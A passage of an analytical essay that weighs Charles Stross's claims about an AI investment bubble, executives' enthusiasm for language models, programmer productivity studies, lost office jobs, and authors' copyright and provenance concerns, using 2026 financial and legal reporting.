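Revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

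*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports that the filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it hadn't spent the money.

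Anthropic now has a visible path to profit, but a risky one. Nolan reports that it has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than the $68 billion annual rate of its third-quarter revenue. Growth is slowing, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the two.

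OpenAI looks weaker. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites media reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Revenue was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2.

Profit looks harder to reach for the industry as a whole. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach puts the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $690 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, they must write off up to $140 billion a year on that year's purchases, before paying for electricity or interest. Dubach also cites Cahn's calculation that AI companies need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify the infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI together are bringing in roughly $118 billion a year, about twice the top of Dubach's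 estimate for all direct AI revenue in 2025 but only a fifth of what Cahn says the industry needs.

Stross can fairly say that the spending has run far ahead of the income. But his claim in *The pivot* that AI data centres are the equivalent of Bored Ape NFTs, digital tokens attached to pictures of cartoon apes, now looks weak. People bought the tokens mainly to resell them, while Anthropic's customers paid $17 billion in three months to use its models. Anthropic also differs from weaker dot-coms such as TheGlobe.com, whose shares rose 606% on their first day of trading although it had no revenue beyond its venture funding (Fortune, 2025).

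### How his forecasts have done

Stross has made at least five forecasts about the bubble, and none has a deadline:

| Made in | Forecast | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The bursting bubble will swallow about a trillion dollars | True of share values, unproven for money invested |
| April 2025 | The collapse "seems to be already happening" | Wrong |
| April 2025 | The government can use spare data centres to identify protesters | Untested, because there is no obvious glut |
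| October 2025 | The crash will dwarf those of 2000 and 2008 | Hasn't happened |
| October 2025 | Users will shift to pre-trained models on local hardware | Feasible, but demand for data centres is still growing |

The April 2025 claim is the easiest to judge. Share prices were plunging on the day he posted it, but the cause was the tariffs. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, closed that day at about 15,600. It reached a record on 6 October 2026, and even after the falls that followed, it was more than 50% above that close.

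The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November 2026, which left it 11.9% below its record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). By 20 November it was about 18% below the record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had by then fallen more than 40% from their October peak. The Nasdaq partly recovered, then fell again on 4 December to 24,187, about 12% below the record.

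Only some of the causes match Stross's reasoning. AP points to rising borrowing costs and to the Democrats' midterm victories, which made government pauses on data-centre construction more likely. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) includes an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that such pauses could threaten around 30% of the new data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028. The fear there is of a shortage of data centres, whereas Stross expects a surplus. Nvidia's 14% drop on 20 November followed reports that regulators were examining its accounts. The fall on 4 December fits his reasoning better, because it coincided with news that OpenAI's sales had stalled.

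None of this is yet on the scale of the crash that began in 2000, in which technology stocks had fallen almost 80% from their peak by October 2002 (New Statesman, 2024). But that crash took two and a half years, and the *New York Times* was reporting a rebound in its first week, so a smaller fall over two months doesn't rule out a repeat. It is also hard to tell when a crash has started. The New Statesman article suggested that people might remember 24 July 2024, when the Nasdaq-100 lost a trillion dollars in market value, as the start of the AI crash, but prices then rose for two more years.

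A crash worse than 2008 would also need bad debts to spread through the financial system, as mortgage losses did then. One early sign of strain is that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reached a record in November, according to Reuters. But US unemployment that month was 4%, the lowest since January 2025, even though the number of jobs fell slightly.

The accuracy of Stross's trillion-dollar forecast depends on what he meant by "swallow". If he meant market value, the figure was far too low, since The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) describes a loss two and a half times as large on 5 November alone. But share values can recover, as they did after July 2024. If he meant money lost permanently, such as spending on a data centre that nobody wants, no loss of that kind has come near a trillion dollars so far.

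### A fall in prices and a collapse of the industry

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and the return they demand. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share every year and want a 5% return. They will pay $100 a share. If they come to expect $4, and want 6% because interest rates have risen, they will pay about $67. The price has fallen by a third, but the company is still profitable and may have kept all its customers.

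The evidence so far points away from a collapse of the industry, in which customers would leave, AI companies would fail and data centres would stand idle. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts, and blamed this for most of its third-quarter loss. If there were spare capacity, short-notice computing would be cheap. Investors are also distinguishing between AI companies. On 4 December an index of chip makers fell 6.4%, while shares in Anthropic, listed about two weeks earlier, rose more than 4% to a record, according to a Chinese market report, 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026).

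In April 2025 Stross expected a glut of data centres that an "emergent dictatorship" in the US could use to identify protesters by sifting through face recognition and phone-tracking data. There is a shortage of computing instead, but the danger he describes doesn't depend on a glut. He notes in the same passage that the Biden administration used this technology to find a few thousand of the January 6 rioters, and a government determined to track its opponents could pay the market price for computing.

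His forecast about local hardware has a better technical basis. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on a laptop. At 16 bits each, those numbers would need 54 gigabytes of memory, but compressing them to 4 bits reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. If such models are good enough for most everyday work, the owners of data centres could lose a lot of money even though AI is useful. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing through September because customers used its models more, so local models have yet to displace the large ones. Companies would still need data centres to train the models that people run at home and to run jobs like the Navier–Stokes search, which used 10,000 agents at once.

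### What a crash would leave behind

Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* agrees with Stross that AI is a bubble that will almost certainly burst, but welcomes much of the spending. It draws on the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculative manias pay for infrastructure that no prudent investor would fund. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Many went bankrupt, but their fibre carried the cheap internet of the following decades.

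AI chips are a poor substitute for fibre. Stratechery notes that most large cloud companies write them off over five years, and that even this may be too long. Chip factories and, above all, power supply are better candidates. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space and power rather than chips, and that such assets last 15 to 20 years. The argument therefore depends on what share of the money goes into long-lived assets. It is also little comfort to the people who lose their savings, since later users got the fibre cheaply only after its builders had gone bust.

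Stross's worry about surveillance depends on a similar assumption, that the machines will outlast the companies that bought them. The short life of the chips weakens that assumption too, because a government that took over a warehouse of them would have only a few years before they were obsolete.

A technology can also be both useful and overpriced. If a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $7 billion over its life, its owners lose $3 billion, even though its customers got something they were willing to pay for. Stross tends to treat the bubble and the uselessness of LLMs as parts of one argument, as in the comparison with NFTs, but a bubble doesn't require LLMs to be useless. He could accept every proof the models produced in 2026 and still argue that investors have paid too much. His label "dot-com 3.0" fits that version of the argument better, since the internet changed most people's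 lives after the dot-com investors lost their money.

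## Managers, workers and authors: his case on labour and copyright

In *Barnum's Law of CEOs*, a blog post from December 2025, Stross proposes that companies buy language models because the models are unusually good at fooling the people who approve the purchase. Anthropic's growing revenue looks like evidence that its customers find the models useful, but Stross's explanation could also account for it. The post's title presumably refers to the showman P. T. Barnum and the saying often attributed to him, that there's a sucker born every minute.

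### Why executives might be easy to fool

Stross finds it odd that senior executives are ordering their staff to use AI even though, he says, it makes programmers less productive. To explain this, he looks at what a chief executive does. A well-run company leaves decisions to the people closest to the work. If two divisions want the same money and their managers can't settle the dispute, it rises through the ranks to the chief executive, who has to decide. Much of the job is therefore listening to arguments and picking a winner. Stross credits this view to a management book by Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, though he was probably thinking of *High Output Management* by Andrew Grove, Moore's successor as chief executive.

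Stross thinks LLMs produce plausible arguments without really answering the question. They most impress people who judge arguments for a living, and he calls them "effectively optimized for bamboozling CEOs". Executives then assume that AI would help their employees as much as it seems to help the executives themselves, and that anyone who avoids it must be lazy or a luddite. This suits AI companies, because chief executives make the biggest purchases and their staff have to go along with them.

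Stross says he is speculating, and the opposite of his middle step could easily be true. Chief executives regularly hear plausible arguments from people who want a bigger budget, so they have more practice than most people at distrusting them. They may also have other reasons to push AI, such as fear of falling behind a competitor or hope of a smaller payroll.

To show how executives differ from everyone else, Stross quotes a survey that found 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees. Dayforce, a company that sells HR software, paid for the survey, which ran online from 22 July to 6 August 2025 and covered about 7,000 professionals in six countries.

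The survey measured who uses AI but didn't show why. An executive who reads reports and writes emails all day has more uses for a chatbot than a laboratory technician does. Executives can approve their own subscriptions, while a junior employee may need permission, or may use a chatbot without saying so. An executive who has told investors that the company is embracing AI also has a reason to report using it. Any of these could explain the gap without anyone having been bamboozled.

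Age seems to matter too. Executives were 45% more likely than Generation Z workers to use AI, which puts usage among those workers at about 60%, or 42% if the figure means percentage points. Either number is well above the 27% for employees in general, even though few people that young are executives. A better test of Stross's idea would compare how much time people at each rank say AI saves them with how much it actually saves.

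At least some evidence that managers are pushing AI on workers comes from Stross's own trade. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, bestselling authors told Wired anonymously that the largest publishers were forcing AI tools into the workflow, and complained of problems including hallucinated quotes.

### Whether AI slows programmers down

"We know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity," Stross wrote in the same post, and he quoted one study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial and published it in July 2025.

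METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

Assigning tasks at random was a strength of the trial, because it stopped the developers from saving the easy ones for the AI. But 16 people is a small sample, and they knew their code so well that they had little to learn from an assistant. METR warned that the trial didn't show that AI failed to speed up most developers, a warning Stross ignores when he says "we know".

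The trial also counts against Barnum's law. The people who misjudged AI so badly were programmers working on code they knew intimately and could test by running it, and nobody had to win them over with a plausible argument. Stross's argument depends on executives being especially gullible, but they may not be if ordinary staff overrate AI too.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% among developers from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The slowdown Stross cited was therefore already out of date, or nearly so, when he published his post.

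*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes a much more dramatic example. One engineer supervised Claude while it converted about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could type.

Sumner isn't a neutral witness, since Anthropic bought Bun a week before Stross published his post. AI is also particularly well suited to this kind of conversion, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and automatic tests can catch many of the differences. METR's developers, by contrast, were making small changes to mature projects, where much of the work was knowing what the other maintainers would accept. A single success also has no control group, though it is hard to believe that one engineer working alone could have finished in close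 to 11 days.

Even with those reservations, the general claim that LLMs make programmers less productive is no longer tenable. Stross's complaint that companies push AI into every line of work "however inappropriate" is stronger, because Sumner's example is no help to an author whose publisher's software has made up a quotation.

### The missing office jobs

If AI does make office workers more productive, they could lose out because employers may need fewer of them. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and lists AI as a possible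 cause.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when the models could do far less office work than they can now. Interest rates had also risen steeply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could still explain much of the later decline, but the total doesn't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

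The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumed growth trend. As a rough illustration, if there were 50 million white-collar jobs and the trend was 1% growth a year, the economy should have added about 1.75 million jobs over three and a half years. At 0.5% a year, it should have added about 875,000. Lowering the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point would therefore remove more than half of a gap this size.

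Economists disagree about the cause in other countries too. The Overspill, a link blog, quotes a Financial Times article that describes a slowdown in entry-level technology hiring across countries. This would be expected if AI took over routine tasks and made senior staff more productive. But Broecke, an economist in the article, says unemployment among young graduates has been getting worse since 2015, and suggests a possible oversupply of graduates, remote work and high interest rates as other causes. Another interviewee, Johnson, reports that many executives outside the technology sector say they need fewer workers than they did before AI.

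Barnum's law could be relevant to that last remark, even if the law is only partly right. An executive who believes that AI can do a junior analyst's work may not hire a junior analyst, whether or not the belief is true. If the executive is wrong, the extra work probably falls on the remaining staff, and the company may start hiring again once the mistake is obvious. If the executive is right, the job is unlikely to come back. The Burning Glass figures can't distinguish between these cases, so they neither support nor refute Stross's view of what AI can do. They do fit his broader claim that the boom's harm falls on workers, if AI turns out to be a major cause.

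### Why Stross doesn't write with AI

Stross avoids chatbots partly to protect his reputation as a novelist, a concern unrelated to how well they write. In a blog post that Tim Boucher quotes, he refuses to create a ChatGPT account because he expects hackers to get the list of users eventually. He thinks it could be "career poison" for a novelist to be found on that list.

*Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл* (Antipov, 2026) reports on Stross's August 2026 post, *On the non-use of AI in my writing process*, in which he says he writes fiction for the sake of the creative process and sees no point in handing it to an algorithm. He advises professional authors to avoid LLMs because of where the training data came from and the legal claims that could follow. He also complains that bots collecting text from his blog periodically overload its old server. He argues that AI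 companies take writers' work without consent and then sell tools that can compete with the writers, which he compares to trying to sell someone their own stolen property.

Stross also worries that if he worked through the outline of an unpublished story with a chatbot, the developer could train the next model on it, and that model could generate something similar for someone else. *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained, in Plain Terms, Why They Won't Touch* (2026), by the writing-software company Writeo, describes this concern in its summary of The Register's 3 August 2026 report on his objections.

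For this to happen, the developer would have to keep the conversation and train on it, which depends on the service and the user's settings. The model would then have to retain something recognisable from the outline. Models are much more likely to repeat a passage that appears many times in their training text than one that appears once, so a close copy of a single outline is improbable. A distinctive premise might survive more easily than the wording, but Stross would probably never find out. He would also have little legal remedy, since copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. It seems reasonable for someone who sells ideas for a living to avoid even a small risk when the benefit is an assistant he doesn't want.

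According to Antipov, Stross would accept one use of a model, which is to analyse a finished manuscript on the writer's own computer. The model could build a timeline of the scenes, record where each character appears and draw a heat map of the names. He thinks a useful assistant should work like a spellchecker, finding information and leaving the creative work to the writer.

A local model avoids the risks of the leaked account and the stolen outline because nothing leaves the computer, but it doesn't resolve Stross's complaint about training data. Developers also trained downloadable models on huge collections of text, and a writer usually can't check whether these included pirated novels. If using Claude means benefiting from stolen books, using a downloaded model may too. Stross could avoid the inconsistency by insisting on a model trained only on licensed or public-domain text.

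Boucher, a writer who has used AI in his own books (not the literary scholar in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*), confirms that people react badly to authors who use these tools, which he thinks is "stupid". "An alien intelligence has literally landed on planet earth," he writes, and science fiction writers, who are uniquely suited to investigating it, are covering their eyes and ears. He fears that if creative and warm-hearted people stay away, people with doctorates in mathematics, who understand less about what the human spirit needs, will control the technology.

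Boucher has a point about investigation, because a critic who won't use the tools has to rely on other people's reports, and the METR trial shows how quickly those go out of date. But Stross has hardly ignored the subject, and a writer can experiment with a chatbot without using it to write a novel. A local model would let him do so without opening an account. Boucher's hope of influence is harder to accept, because a novelist who subscribes to ChatGPT gets no say in how OpenAI trains it.

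### Proving who wrote a book

John Scalzi, the American author of the *Old Man's War* series, shares Stross's dislike of these tools but worries more about evidence. *Another Reason Not to Use “AI” For Your Writing* (Scalzi, 2026) discusses a high-profile debut novel that was withdrawn from publishing and film consideration after people asked whether its author had used AI to write it. If so, publishers and film companies might be unable to register the copyright or establish a clear chain of title, the record of who owns a work and who can sell it.

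US copyright law requires a human author, so text that a machine wrote without a substantial human contribution gets no protection. A studio could pay for such a novel and be unable to stop anyone else from filming it. Even a suspicion of machine authorship can therefore be expensive, and a writer can't easily prove that a chatbot wasn't involved. Scalzi objects to Microsoft's Copilot in Word and Google's Gemini in Google Docs for this reason. Writeo quotes him as saying that having these assistants "hovering around my writing at all is bad enough from a provenance standpoint".

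Publishers may turn to software meant to detect AI text, but it often makes mistakes. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 novels written by people and 50 written by machines, and its detector flags 90% of the machine-written novels and 5% of the human ones. It will flag 45 machine-written novels and 50 human ones, so more than half of the suspected authors will be innocent.

Established writers can defend themselves by pointing to books they published before ChatGPT existed. Scalzi calls this a competitive advantage, and Antipov reports that Scalzi thinks it is unfair to newcomers, who have no earlier books to point to. His remedy is contracts that require people, not AI, to do all the work, including editing, translation and cover art. New writers can at least keep dated drafts, though a dishonest author could fake those.

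Scalzi's worry makes Stross's fear of a leaked account easier to understand. An account wouldn't prove that Stross had used a chatbot for his fiction, but he would have to explain it. After more than twenty years of publishing novels, he could survive that far more easily than a beginner.

### What the courts have decided about books and training

Stross's comparison with stolen property raises a legal question that a US court has partly answered. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to develop Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books. It had also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The company's defence was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant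 copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, because the company used them to build something very different from the books. He ruled that scanning the printed copies it had bought was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude reproduced their books for its users, so the ruling didn't decide how the law would treat that.

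Anthropic agreed to settle the remaining piracy claims for at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books (Willison, 2025, *6th September 2025*). A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, according to an AP report that Tsai (2026) quotes. Antipov includes Stross among the authors taking part.

US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. For 500,000 books, the maximum would have been $75 billion, fifty times the settlement, which explains why Anthropic preferred to settle. Words Deferred's *Reblog* notes that a handful of authors opted out and filed their own lawsuits, presumably hoping to get closer to the maximum, and that dozens of other cases against AI companies were still pending.

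The ruling supports Stross's complaint about piracy but gives him much less support on consent. If Anthropic had bought a new $25 hardback, an author on a 10% royalty would have received $2.50, and nothing if the copy was second-hand. Under Alsup's ruling, the company could then have scanned either copy and trained on it without asking. Stross can still call this wrong, since a court's view of the law doesn't settle what is fair to writers, but he can't call all of it theft in the legal sense.

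His complaint about competition is less settled. Alsup rejected the argument that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, comparing it to objecting that schools teach children to write. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticised that comparison in a similar case against Meta. He reasoned that a model can help people produce enormous numbers of competing works, and that in many cases the harm to the market could defeat a fair use defence. Meta still won because the authors who sued it had presented almost no evidence of such harm. Future plaintiffs would need to show that machine-written books reduced their sales. The number of those books wouldn't be enough, because few people might read them, just as Deezer's many AI tracks are rarely played.
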